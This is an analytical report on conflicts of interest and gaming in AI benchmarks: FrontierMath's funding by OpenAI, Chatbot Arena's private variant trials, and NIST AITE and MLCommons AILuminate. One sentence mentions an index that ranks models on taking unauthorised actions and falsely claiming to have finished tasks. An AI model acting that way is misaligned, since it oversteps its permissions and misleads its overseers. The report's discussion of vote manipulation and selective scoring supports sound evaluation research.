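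The oral promise also covered only training. A developer that never trains on a problem can still run each new version of its model on the test and keep the changes that raise the score. After enough rounds, the model scores higher than its general ability justifies. Nat McAleese of OpenAI publicly denied this too, writing that the company had not used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o1 or o3 at all. No evidence has emerged that he was wrong, but outsiders would need OpenAI's development records to confirm his statement.

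### The critics and Epoch AI's reply

The AI critic Gary Marcus called OpenAI's presentation of o3 "manipulative and disgraceful". He wanted OpenAI to disclose its business terms with Epoch AI and any direct or indirect use of FrontierMath problems in training. Meyer (2025) reports in *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’* that OpenAI had not answered Fortune's question about training when the article appeared.

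The main complaints don't depend on proof that OpenAI cheated. OpenAI could test its models on FrontierMath whenever it liked, while rivals couldn't get the problems. Mathematicians who might have refused to help an AI company had no chance to do so. And readers who saw a jump from 2% to 25% believed that nobody in the industry had the answers, which made the jump look better supported than it was.

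Glazer thought the score was genuine and argued that OpenAI had no incentive to lie about its internal results, though he added that Epoch AI couldn't vouch for them before an independent test. The argument about incentives is weak because OpenAI used the result in its marketing, where a twelvefold improvement is very helpful.

Epoch AI's better argument is that high-quality tests on this scale need a lot of money. It added that working with industry can make them more useful. The funding problem has probably grown since, because people who can do more than the models are rarely cheap to hire. In a talk published by AI Engineer (2026), a speaker presenting the case of Surge AI, which sells training data, argued that useful tests increasingly require such people.

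The cost of a benchmark can justify taking a company's money, but it doesn't justify hiding the company's name and only partly justifies giving it the answers. A sponsor that gets nothing exclusive has less reason to pay, but Epoch AI could have offered early results or test runs on request while keeping the solutions to itself. Besiroglu conceded that Epoch AI should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors about the sponsor.

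### Did access raise OpenAI's scores?

In April 2025, Epoch AI tested the version of o3 that OpenAI had released and got about 10%, well below OpenAI's figure of 25%, but the two figures measure different things. OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, had said in December that the 25% came from "aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning a great deal of computing on each problem. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower* reports that the released version used less computing. OpenAI may also have used better supporting software and a different selection of problems, 180 instead of 290, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. The gap is too large to be chance, but any of these differences could have contributed to it, so it is poor evidence of contamination.

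Comparing problems whose solutions OpenAI had with problems whose solutions it lacked is more informative. By 2026, FrontierMath had 290 private problems in its original set, called Tiers 1–3, and another 48 in Tier 4, an exceptionally difficult set. For the held-out part of Tiers 1–3, OpenAI had the questions but not the solutions. For the held-out part of Tier 4, Epoch AI had given it neither. The results come from Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* and Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*:

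| Model and set | Solved, where OpenAI had the solutions | Solved, where it didn't |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 5 of 28 (18%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 7 of 28 (25%) | 11 of 20 (55%) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |

Epoch AI correctly concluded from the first row that there was "no evidence of over-fitting". But if the two groups of problems were equally hard and access made no difference, a gap that large in either direction would occur only about 3% of the time. The held-out problems were probably easier, which could mask some benefit from access.

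The last row suggests the opposite, but its 10-point gap has a 95% interval from about −5 to +25, which is compatible with both no benefit from access and a very large one.

Adding a rival's model would help, because it would have seen neither group. If it showed the same gap as OpenAI's model, the difficulty of the problems would explain the gap. If OpenAI's model did relatively better on the problems it could have seen, access would be a more likely explanation. The overall scores already provide some evidence. In 2025, Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think solved one fewer problem than GPT-5 Pro on Tier 4, as Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports, even though OpenAI had 28 of the 48 solutions. Access can't have helped much there, unless OpenAI's model was otherwise clearly weaker.

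### Errors in two-fifths of the problems

Secrecy also made it harder to find mistakes. In October 2025, Epoch AI knew of uncorrected errors in 2% of the problems and, to be conservative, assumed an error rate of 10%, according to its *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models*. It then used AI to help review the whole benchmark. In June 2026, it released a second version that corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed another 12, or 42% in total. The new version has 338 problems, 12 of them public, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*.

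OpenAI was the only model developer that could compare its models' answers with most of the official ones, so it had a better chance than its rivals of spotting errors that lowered its scores. Epoch AI's *Funders*, a list of donors and clients, includes the "FrontierMath Data Audit" among Epoch AI's 2026 work with OpenAI but doesn't describe OpenAI's part in it. An earlier correction, in January 2026, raised the scores of OpenAI models only. Epoch AI also re-examined other models' answers or ran the strongest models again, so the correction isn't evidence of favouritism, but a rival would have to rely on Epoch AI's account of those checks.

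The errors offer a way to investigate the old suspicion. Where an official answer was wrong, a model that solved the problem without access to that answer would usually get a different one. If OpenAI's early models reproduced the wrong official answers more often than rivals' models did, that would suggest they had been exposed to those answers. The comparison with rivals is needed because some of the wrong answers are mistakes any model might make. Epoch AI could check this from its old test records.

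### What Epoch AI changed

In January 2025, Epoch AI promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they take part, and to disclose both publicly. It now states on its benchmark pages that OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to "a subset" of it, and links to a fuller statement. Our World in Data prints the same notice beside its chart in *Share of FrontierMath problems solved correctly by AI models* (2026), where people who never visit Epoch AI's site can see it.

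OpenAI had the questions for 318 (94%) of the 338 private problems in the first version of FrontierMath, and the solutions for 265 (78%). Calling this "a subset" is accurate but understates OpenAI's access.

Epoch AI has been more specific about some other deals. When it tested Grok 4, it disclosed that the model's developer, xAI, had paid for the evaluation and provided computing credits. It said it had signed no confidentiality agreement and publishes all results regardless of performance. It published Grok 4's score of 2% on Tier 4. In its list of funders, Epoch AI also discloses that it invests some of its money in AI and semiconductor shares. It gives sums for most of its donors but none for its corporate clients, so readers can't tell how much it depends on OpenAI.

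By September 2026, OpenAI's special access mattered less to the rankings. OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 Astra* that the model scored 97.6% on the corrected Tier 4, which is consistent with solving 40 of the 41 private problems, and called the test saturated. Anthropic had no access to the solutions, but its Claude Fable 5.1 scored 87.8%, or 36 problems, so a developer evidently didn't need the answers to do well.

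Epoch AI has built two successors to FrontierMath on different terms. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation, funded the pilot of one, FrontierMath: Open Problems, which consists of problems that mathematicians have tried and failed to solve. According to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, Epoch AI alone owns this benchmark and sells access to the programs that check solutions. Any developer can buy access, though OpenAI was the only buyer at the launch in July 2026. Buyers have the advantage of checking as many attempts as they like, but they can't see the answers beforehand because nobody has found them.

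The other successor, FrontierMath Erdős, contains 68 unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a test whose problems and code are all public. Each model gets one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300, and must write a proof that a computer can verify. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, and the other four models solved none. People will publish solutions over time, so Epoch AI plans to compare later models only on problems that were still unsolved when those models' training data ended. This design removes the conflict over secret answers, but it works only in fields where a program can check a solution that no human already knows.

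### Companies that sell training data and rank models

OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and also competes on it. Scale AI, the maker of SWE-Bench Pro, has a different conflict of interest, because it sells training data to model developers and also ranks their models. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (Bansal and Maini, 2025) shows that Scale AI listed OpenAI and Cohere as customers while it evaluated both companies' models on its private SEAL leaderboards.

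Such a company could design a test around its customers' strengths, or favour them by accident. If the same experts write training answers and judge models, they may prefer models that learned to write as they do. Bansal and Maini simulated this using the AI models GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the experts at two rival data companies. Each wrote answers to 10,000 instructions. The researchers trained one copy of a small Mistral model on GPT-4o's answers and another on Claude's, then had both GPT-4o and Claude compare the two copies' replies to about 800 new questions.

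The copy trained on GPT-4o's answers roughly tied when GPT-4o was the judge, winning 50.7% of the time, but clearly lost when Claude was, winning only 39.1%. The experiment can't show which judge was biased, since the Claude-trained copy may have been better and GPT-4o may have favored the copy trained on its own answers. Human experts may also judge differently from AI models, and Bansal and Maini state that they don't see the effect in the actual SEAL rankings. The bias would matter less on tests with fixed answers, such as FrontierMath, where nobody has to judge style.

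A data seller can also profit when every model does badly. For example, a test that exposes a weakness in legal reasoning is a good advertisement for legal training data. Sacra's investor report *Benchmark Proliferation Threatens AfterQuery* describes how AfterQuery uses published benchmarks to help sell its datasets, and names Mercor, Scale AI and Labelbox as companies building their own leaderboards or tests.

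Customers take conflicts of interest seriously. Antoine Buteau's *The Human Data Supply Chain Behind Frontier AI* cites a Reuters report that Google planned to leave Scale AI after Meta invested in it, because rival developers feared that their secrets would leak. They were worried about training data rather than rankings, but Scale AI handles both.

OpenAI's conflict of interest is easier to check than a data seller's, because an auditor can count the solutions OpenAI received and compare its scores with and without them. A data seller's customers can benefit from the choice of topics or the judges' taste without ever seeing a test question. Bansal and Maini propose that evaluators publish a "Financial Incentive Statement" and separate their sales and evaluation staff, as financial firms must. A useful statement would disclose which ranked developers are customers and whether the same people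 produce training data and judge models.

### A model disclosure statement

Suppose that Acme, a chatbot developer, pays for a new version of RailDesk, the imaginary benchmark of station enquiries. The passengers' association will write 500 unpublished questions, and Acme will get 400 of them with their answers. The association would owe contributors something like this before they start work:

> Acme makes a chatbot that RailDesk will test. Acme is paying for the benchmark and will own your questions. It will receive 400 of the 500, with answers, and may use them to test its products during development. It has agreed in writing not to train on them, and we can inspect its records. You may withdraw your questions at any time before we deliver them.

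Rival developers need to know how the deal affects competition:

> Acme has had 400 questions since 1 March and can run them as often as it likes. You can buy the same access at the same price. Nobody outside the association has the other 100. We run every published test ourselves, with the same settings for all companies. When we correct a question, we tell all developers on the same day and regrade everyone's earlier answers.

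Most readers will see only the score, so their version has to be short enough to print beside it:

Acme paid for RailDesk and has the answers to 80% of the questions. Its chatbot scored 81% on those questions and 74% on the rest. This 7-point gap has a margin of error of about 9 points. Chatbots from companies without access scored 72% and 71%.

Acme could still keep a good deal to itself:

| Acme may keep confidential | The association must disclose |
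|---|---|
| The unpublished questions and answers | How many Acme has, and since when |
| The exact payment | That Acme paid, and roughly what share of the association's income it provides |
| The names of staff who can open the files | How many there are, and whether any of them train models |
| The name and launch date of an unreleased product | That the association tests products before release, and whether Acme can block a result |
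| Ordinary commercial clauses, such as liability | Clauses on ownership, access, training and publication |
| Its identity as sponsor, until the benchmark appears | Its identity to contributors from the start, under a confidentiality agreement if necessary |

The measure in the last row would have burdened OpenAI very little. FrontierMath's contributors had already signed agreements to keep the problems secret, and they could have agreed to keep the sponsor's name secret too. The public would have learned the name in November 2024, about six weeks earlier than it did.

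## Chatbot Arena: private trials before a public ranking

Chatbot Arena is a website that ranks AI models by which answers its users prefer. It began at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2023, became a company called LMArena in 2025, and took the name Arena in January 2026. It has no fixed questions or reference answers, so strictly speaking it isn't a benchmark, but companies and investors use its scores as if it were. Developers can't get the answers in advance, as OpenAI did with FrontierMath, but they can privately test many versions of a model on the site, then decide which one to release with a public score.

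### How votes become a rating

A user types any request, two randomly chosen models reply without their names, and the user picks the better reply or declares a tie. The site calls this a battle. Counting each model's wins would be unfair, because a model that mostly met weak opponents would look strong. Arena instead gives every model $i$ a rating $R_i$, and the gap between two ratings predicts how often one model will beat the other:

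$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_j - R_i)/400}}$$

If model $i$ has 1,300 points and model $j$ has 1,200, the exponent is −0.25. Ten to that power is about 0.56, so $i$ should win $1/1.56$, or 64%, of their battles. With a lead of 20 points, it should win only 52.9%.

A program finds the ratings that best fit all the recorded votes, using what statisticians call the Bradley-Terry model. This method can compare two AI models that voters have never compared directly, as long as they have opponents in common. People often call the ratings Elo scores, after the chess system. However, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, point out that Elo gives recent games more weight, while Arena assumes that a model doesn't change and weights its old and new votes equally.

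### The Llama 4 episode

In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4, a family of models that anyone can download, including one called Maverick. Meta had earned a very high rating on the leaderboard with "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", a version customised to appeal to human voters, but people who downloaded Maverick got a different model.

LMArena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles so that people could judge the replies. It also added the downloadable version to the site to rate it separately, and tightened its rules. In a statement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), LMArena wrote that Meta's reading of its policy "did not match what we expect from model providers" and that Meta should have been clearer about the customisation.

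Even if every vote was honest and the rating was accurate, a buyer could have learned little from it about the model on offer. LMArena was right to blame Meta, but it had also listed the score without making sure that the rated model was the same as the one on offer.

### What *The Leaderboard Illusion* found

Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) accused the site of favouring a few large companies. Many of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard. They disclose this and say they began investigating because one of Cohere's models seemed to get too few battles.

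They combined records of about 2 million battles, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. Most of the records came from data LMArena published. To find models being tested privately, they also collected 5,800 battles from the live site between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had made them.

"The Leaderboard Illusion" counted 27 private variants from Meta in the month before Llama 4 and 10 from Google. Meta's total was 43 including the separate leaderboard for images. The paper found none from academic laboratories. The counts are approximate because they rely on models' own statements about who made them, which can be wrong, but LMArena's long reply to the paper doesn't dispute them. Arena's own list of announcements also shows that private trials were common, with more than 300 by April 2025, compared with just over 400 public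 models.

Models from large companies also appeared in more battles. The most frequently shown model from Google or OpenAI appeared in 34% of battles on its busiest day, compared with 22% for xAI, 17.9% for Meta and 3.3% for Reka, a small start-up. Over the whole period, OpenAI received an estimated 20.4% of the data and Google 19.2%.

Extra battles make a model's rating more precise and give its developer more user requests. A company that runs its own model sees every request sent to it, but a developer whose model runs on someone else's servers could ask LMArena for only 20% of the data from its battles. The requests are useful to developers because some recur. Singh and colleagues found that 7.3% of the requests from December 2024 were repeated word for word in January.

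To see how much such data could help, they trained three copies of a small Cohere model with different shares of Arena data. GPT-4o then chose between each copy's answers and those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult requests taken from the site.

| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
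| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, fell slightly. Training on Arena's requests evidently improves a model's answers to similar requests, at least as rated by an AI judge. The experiment can't show whether any company has trained its models this way, although Singh and colleagues think it is likely.

They also found that 205 of the 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in battles, though LMArena officially listed only 47 as retired. Retirement freezes a model's record while the requests keep changing. Russian, for example, went from 1% of requests in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024, so a model that was good at Russian but retired early would have an unfairly low rating. Retirement was somewhat more common among open models (88–89%) than proprietary ones (80%).

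Finally, the team submitted its own Cohere models. Two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B scored 1,052 and 1,069, each with a margin of about 20 points, and four other models fell between them. If those are 95% margins, identical models would score at least this far apart about a quarter of the time. Two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. Identical models would show a gap that large only about 3% of the time, so users probably preferred the higher-scoring version.

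### The best of 27

Suppose a developer submits 27 variants, each with a true rating of 1,300, and each gets about 1,200 votes against well-matched opponents. The standard error of each variant's win rate is 1.44 percentage points. Near 50%, one rating point changes the expected win rate by 0.144 percentage points, so the standard error of the rating is about 10 points.

Some variants will be lucky and others unlucky. If the errors are independent and follow a normal distribution, the luckiest of 27 will be about 2.0 standard errors above the truth on average. The developer releases that one, and the leaderboard shows 1,320 for a model worth 1,300. Statisticians call this selection bias. It grows quickly over the first few trials and slowly after that:

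| Variants tested | Average excess of the best score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 3 | 8.5 |
| 10 | 15.4 |
| 27 | 20.0 |
| 50 | 22.5 |

A 20-point lead raises the chance of getting the better answer from 50% to 52.9%, a difference a user would hardly notice. On a crowded leaderboard, though, 20 points can move a model several places. For example, four other models ranked between Cohere's identical copies.

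Fresh votes remove the bias if people cast them after the developer has chosen which model to release, and on exactly that model. The luck that helped the model get chosen doesn't affect these votes, so a rating calculated only from them would average 1,300. If the site pools old and fresh votes, the remaining bias is proportional to the share of old ones. With 1,200 old votes and 2,000 fresh ones, 7.5 of the 20 points remain. Reducing the bias to 2 points takes 10,800 fresh votes.

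Arena can leave old votes out of a model's score. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* records that in July 2026 it recalculated the scores of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on four leaderboards, using only votes from 1 July onwards. Arena gave no reason, and its general policy doesn't require such a recalculation for models that have been through private trials.

Real variants also differ in quality, or at least in how much the site's users like them. If their true ratings have a standard deviation of 10 points, and the measurement error also has a standard deviation of 10, the top scorer of 27 will score about 28 points above the average variant. Fresh votes will reduce that lead to about 14 points, its real advantage with these users, because the rest was luck.

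That advantage may not carry over to other uses. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, observes that the site's voters tend to favour bulleted lists and answers of a certain length. If a developer makes 27 versions and keeps the one whose formatting people like best, its rating can accurately measure what Arena's users prefer, but a hospital or a law firm may want something else. More votes from the same people can't show whether the rating holds for those other users, which is a question of external validity.

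None of this is an estimate of how much Meta gained, because its variants weren't equally good, some may have been trials for different products, and nobody outside Meta and LMArena has seen the variants' scores.

### The operator's reply

LMArena answered within days. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* thanked the researchers for their suggestions and disputed six claims. Singh and colleagues then revised some of them:

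| Disputed claim | LMArena's reply | In the revised paper |
|---|---|---|
| Open models get only 8.8% of the data | The figure is 40.9%; the paper left out open-weight models such as Llama | Amended: 29.7% for open-weight models and 8.9% for fully open-source ones |
| Private trials can add 100 points | The simulation used an arbitrary spread of scores; the real gain is about 11 points after 50 trials and 3,000 votes, and fades to zero | Amended: about 50 points from 20 variants |
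| Identical models can get notably different scores | The margins of error overlap, and the paper omitted them | Kept, with the margins shown |
| Large companies get special treatment in private trials | Any developer can submit as many variants as the site can handle; Cohere had nine in 2025, two to three times as many as xAI or OpenAI | Kept |
| The policy on private trials was undisclosed | LMArena had published its rules in March 2024 | Kept |
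| Arena data can improve performance by 112% | The test was ArenaHard, with an AI judge and no human votes | The abstract specifies ArenaHard |

LMArena was right about the open models. The two amended figures add up to 38.6%, close to LMArena's 40.9%. The remaining difference could come from the dates or from what each side counted. In June 2025, LMArena wrote that over 40% of battles "include an open model". Each battle has two models, so this isn't the same as open models filling 40% of the places.

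LMArena was also right that 100 points was far too high for luck alone. The simple calculation above gives about 14 points for 50 equally strong variants with 3,000 votes each, close to LMArena's figure of 11. The revised figure of 50 points from 20 variants requires variants that differ a good deal, so it mostly reflects real differences in appeal. A summary box in the revised paper still gives the gain from 10 variants as about 100 points.

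The overlapping margins are a weaker defence. They are consistent with the two Aya copies being equally good, which nobody disputes, but a developer that can publish the higher of two scores benefits from this kind of noise.

On disclosure, LMArena's own reply counts against it, because it promised that a future policy would "explicitly state" that all developers may test multiple variants before release. The existing rules had been public for a year, but a small laboratory reading them might not have realised that it could submit a dozen models. Even if the rules treated all developers equally, they favoured those who knew this was allowed.

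The most important disagreement was over the publication rule. LMArena publishes a score only if the developer releases the model, and it argued that this stops companies from just reporting the highest score they got. The rule does stop a company from advertising the score of a model nobody else can use, but as Willison objected, the company can release whichever variant scored highest, and the other 26 results never appear. LMArena answered that helping developers find their best model is a good thing. That is fair when the variants really differ in quality, but it doesn't justify hiding how many the developer tested. Willison asked for a footnote to each top score giving the number of variants tested and their results.

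*The Leaderboard Illusion* later appeared at NeurIPS, the AI conference, with an abstract that no longer named companies. In that version, an unnamed developer tested 27 private variants before one model entered the public ranking in second place. The central complaint about choosing scores did not change.

### What changed by late 2026

Singh and colleagues had made five recommendations. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, its current policy, adopts only one of them in full:

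| Recommendation | Arena's policy |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those of private variants, with no withdrawals | Developers get the results privately and can withdraw an unreleased model during the trial |
| Set a public limit on private variants, such as three at a time | Multiple variants, "subject to our system's constraints" |
| Retire equal shares of proprietary, open-weight and open-source models | No quota; Arena may retire a model that has a newer version, for example, or cheaper and better rivals |
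| Choose battles that most reduce uncertainty in the ratings | Usually equal chances for public models, with adjustments for "leaderboard integrity and overall user experience" |
| List every retired model | Arena keeps a public list |

A limit of three variants would have helped less than it seems, because the best of three equal variants still gains 8.5 points in the example above. Publishing every score would have let readers see the whole range, which would have helped more.

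Arena chose to label the scores instead. In its 2025 reply, it planned to mark a score "provisional" until the model got 2,000 fresh votes, but only if the developer had tested more than 10 variants in parallel. A company that tested exactly 10 would have avoided the label despite an average gain of 15 points. Since September 2025, Arena has marked the score of any model that went through an anonymous trial as "preliminary" until the model has "enough fresh votes" after release. The new label covers more models, but Arena no longer specifies how many votes they need.

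The rules on early releases address the Llama 4 problem more directly. A developer can get a public score for a model up to two weeks before its general release if it confirms in writing that the tested and released versions are identical. If Arena finds a difference, it removes the model until it has tested the released version. The developer must also keep the model available for at least 30 days.

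Arena's sampling rule has become vaguer. The 30 April 2026 version of its policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, included an example in which Arena might show new and leading models more often, but the current version doesn't. Arena says it reweights votes so that uneven sampling doesn't bias the ratings. Reweighting can correct the ratings, but developers whose models appear more often still collect more user requests. Arena also still gives developers the conversations from private trials to help them improve their models. At least 20% of battles must be between public models, so up to 80% can include an unreleased one.

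### Ranking the customers

Chatbot Arena was still largely an academic project during the private trials of early 2025. In May 2025, LMArena announced $100 million in funding and promised to remain "a neutral, open, community-driven space". That September, it began selling evaluations to model developers and other companies. In *ai evaluations*, its announcement of the service, LMArena promised that all models would go through the same process "with no preferential treatment".

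Sales of the paid service grew fast, reaching $100 million in annualised revenue by June 2026, according to Constantin (2026) in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*. In October, Arena raised another $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026). At the same time, it launched an Alignment Index, which ranks models by how often they show behaviours such as taking unauthorised actions or falsely claiming to have finished a task.

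Arena now ranks models from companies that pay it. According to Sacra, customers pay based on how many battles, votes and prompts their evaluations use, and demand follows developers' release cycles. A developer that tests 27 variants in the paid service therefore brings in far more money than one that tests a single model. If paid tests replace free trials, a strict limit on variants would reduce Arena's revenue. The leaderboard policy doesn't mention payment, so readers can't tell whether a model's developer is a customer or whether the listed variant first went through paid tests.

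There is no evidence that Arena has raised a customer's rating. It has good reason not to, because its evaluations would lose much of their value if people stopped trusting the ranking. But LMArena had the same incentive to protect that trust in 2025, and it still didn't disclose how many variants each company had tried.

### Later checks on the rankings

Arena has found and corrected several faults itself. In September 2025, it began removing votes from users with statistically abnormal voting patterns. In May 2026, it added votes from a new source, ordinary chats that the site turns into battles partway through. These votes favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model used earlier in the conversation. Arena added terms to its statistical model to correct for both biases, and recorded this in its changelog.

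Outside researchers have mostly tested how easily the ranking can change. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025) searched for the votes whose removal would change the order most, and found that removing a handful could change the top places. The top models can therefore be too close for first place to mean much, but because those votes have to be picked deliberately, the result doesn't show that the leader is usually wrong.

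Fleisig and colleagues simulated manipulation of the ranking using about 100,000 public votes covering 55 models. Adding up to 10,000 dishonest votes could raise a model by as many as 20 places, and gains of two or three places often took fewer than 2,000. Some of the dishonest votes were cast in battles between other models, because lowering a rival's score can also move the favoured model up the ranking.

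The researchers could also raise a model's ranking without casting dishonest votes, by adding 10 copies of another model against which the favoured model did better than its rivals did. One model rose from 19th place to 4th this way, although most gains were between one and seven places. The simulations used published data, so they show weaknesses in the rating method, but not whether Arena's filters would catch an attack on the live site or whether anyone has tried one.

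Arena publishes its ranking code and a fraction of the votes, and states that anyone can audit its leaderboard. Outsiders can use this material to check the arithmetic, but Singh and colleagues found that LMArena had removed the private battles from its published data, so an auditor can't count a company's trials or see the scores it chose not to use. Arena could show the number of variants beside each score, along with a second rating based only on votes cast after release, without revealing anything about the models that stayed private.

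## Tests kept secret: NIST's AITE and MLCommons' AILuminate

Chatbot Arena has no answer key to leak, because its users write new requests every day. Makers of tests with fixed answers have to protect those answers, most obviously by keeping the test secret. The US standards agency, NIST, does this in a new programme called AITE, and the consortium MLCommons does it in AILuminate, a safety benchmark. Secrecy helps keep items out of training data, but it can also leave many errors undiscovered, as with FrontierMath.

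### AITE: the model goes to the data

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency, launched its Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE) in July 2026. The programme's home page, *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, gives August as the start of the evaluation period.

A tester usually sends its questions to the company that runs the model. In AITE, companies submit their models to NIST, which tests them in an isolated computer environment on data that other participants can't see. The road map published by NIST (2026) describes two ways to take part:

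- **Data providers** supply an original dataset that nobody else can get, plus a task to perform on it. A hospital, for example, could supply scans that it isn't allowed to publish. In return, it would learn how well leading models read them, without having to run the tests itself.
- **Model providers** submit a model and learn how it compares with others on the same data and metrics.

NIST keeps the test items secret but publishes the dataset's name, the task, the metric, the model's name and score, and a measure of uncertainty. According to NIST's *AITE Overview*, results for all submitted systems go online with the submitting organisation's name. A company could still enter 27 versions of a model, as Meta did on Chatbot Arena, but readers would see all 27 scores. The road map's commitment is slightly looser, since it covers each "eligible" model without defining the word.

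NIST promises in its FAQ to protect both data and models as controlled unclassified information, a US government label for unclassified material that officials may not share freely. A company whose model is worth billions may still not want to hand it over. Taking part is also voluntary, so a developer that expects a poor result can stay away. NIST doesn't say in the road map or the FAQ whether one organisation can provide both a dataset and a model. An organisation that did both would know the answers to part of the test.

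AITE is still tiny. NIST wants to expand it to hundreds of tests in four phases but has set no dates for them. In the first phase, NIST will accept only a "very limited number" of new tests and models.

### Three tests and one unnamed model

AITE started with three tests, all of which combine images and text. NIST's *AITE Test Results* gives scores for them, with 95% intervals. Lower is better in each case:

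| Test | What the model gets | What it must answer | Trials | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum dots | Part of a diagram showing how a device for trapping single electrons responds to voltage | The probabilities that it shows no dot, one dot or two | 641 | Mean squared error 0.27 (0.24–0.30) |
| Human genome | An image of a small stretch of the genome and a description of its variants | Whether all the variants were identified correctly | 10,000 | Average error rate 0.561 (0.549–0.572) |
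| Public safety | Three frames from a video | Whether they show evidence of an emergency or similar event | 3,000 | Detection cost 0.069 (0.031–0.104) |

All three scores belong to "Example Model 1", an open-source model from autumn 2025 that NIST doesn't name. Its submission date is 1 May, before the programme opened, and it was the only entry in mid-August 2026. By then, AITE had shown that its procedure worked from end to end but had no results to help anyone choose between commercial models.

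The genome metric gives equal weight to two error rates, one for false alarms and one for misses. If it is a plain average, as its name suggests, a model that always gave the same answer would score 0.5, and random guessing would score 0.5 on average. Example Model 1's whole interval lies above 0.5, which would mean it did worse than guessing.

The model may have misread the images in a consistent way. The grading program could also have swapped "yes" and "no", much as the code in Li and colleagues' audit counted the more stereotyped sentence as the correct one. Nothing else suggests that NIST made this mistake. If the items were public, anyone could check by looking at a few dozen answers, but because they are secret, only someone with access to the data can.

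The quantum-dot score is also hard to interpret because it depends on whether NIST averages the squared errors over the three states or adds them. Suppose each image has one definite correct state. A model that always answered "one third each" would then have a mean squared error of 0.22 with averaging and 0.67 with adding. Example Model 1's score of 0.27 is worse than that uninformative answer in the first case and far better in the second. The detection cost also depends on how heavily NIST weights a missed emergency against a false alarm. NIST could make all three results much easier to understand by printing the score for guessing, and ideally one for human experts, beside them.

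NIST warns that a model's performance on these tasks may not carry over to new data or tasks, and it forbids companies from presenting a result as a government endorsement.

### AILuminate: public practice, private exam

MLCommons is a consortium of companies and researchers, best known for tests of computer speed. Its AILuminate benchmark measures how often a chatbot gives a harmful reply to prompts designed to provoke one. Version 1.0, released in December 2024, covered 12 kinds of hazard, including violent crime, self-harm, defamation and poor medical advice.

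AILuminate had about 24,000 prompts, half for practice and half for the official test. Developers could use the practice prompts to find weaknesses before the official test, and anyone could download about a tenth of the practice prompts. MLCommons kept the official prompts hidden. The split also helps detect gaming, because a model that does much better on the practice prompts than on the official ones has probably been tuned to the practice set.

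AI models judge whether each reply breaks the benchmark's published rules. The final grade mostly depends on how the chatbot compares with a reference system built from small open models:

| Grade | Share of harmful replies |
|---|---|
| Excellent | Below 0.1% |
| Very good | Less than half the reference system's share |
| Good | Between half and one and a half times its share |
| Fair | One and a half to three times its share |
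| Poor | More than three times its share |

If the reference system gave harmful replies 2% of the time, a chatbot with a rate of 1.1% and another with 2.9% would both be graded "good", although the second fails more than twice as often. The top grade, "excellent", depends heavily on the accuracy of the AI judges, because a chatbot can give at most 11 harmful replies to 12,000 prompts and still earn it. If the judges wrongly marked one harmless reply in 500 as harmful, they would report about 24 false violations, and a chatbot that gave no harmful replies would miss the top grade unless MLCommons corrected for such errors.

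Outsiders can read AILuminate's hazard definitions, inspect the testing software and try the public prompts on any chatbot. But they can't reproduce an official grade without the official prompts, so they have to trust MLCommons, whose members include companies with models in the ranking. Testing a chatbot that runs on its developer's servers also requires sending the hidden prompts to that developer, which AITE does not require.

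### The Benchmark Ceiling model

Both programmes hide their items and publish much of their procedure. In *The Benchmark Ceiling*, Esposito and Zhang recommend this combination on the basis of an economic model. In simplified form, its main equation is

$$B_{t+1} = (1-\delta)\,B_t + A.$$

Here $B_t$ is the benchmark's validity in year $t$, $\delta$ is the share of that validity lost each year, and $A$ is the validity the maker adds by writing and checking new items. Publishing items raises $\delta$ because it exposes them to training and gaming, and $\delta$ also rises as models improve. Publishing procedures raises $A$ because it makes the maker more accountable. Money, expert help and independence from the companies under test also raise $A$.

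Suppose, using invented numbers, that validity starts at 100 and the maker adds $A = 10$ points a year. A hidden test that loses 10% a year stays at 100. If publishing the items raises the loss to 30%, validity falls to 80 after one year and 66 after two, and settles at about 33. If the maker keeps the items hidden but publishes its procedures, and the extra scrutiny raises $A$ to 15, validity climbs towards 150.

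Esposito and Zhang don't estimate any of these numbers. The directions of the effects are assumptions too:

| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| Publishing items exposes them to training and gaming | Assumed, though contamination studies support it |
| Exposure makes a benchmark lose validity faster | Assumed |
| Publishing procedures makes makers more accountable | Assumed |
| Accountability leads to better renewal | Assumed |
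| Private makers invest too little | Follows from the assumption that they capture only part of a test's value |
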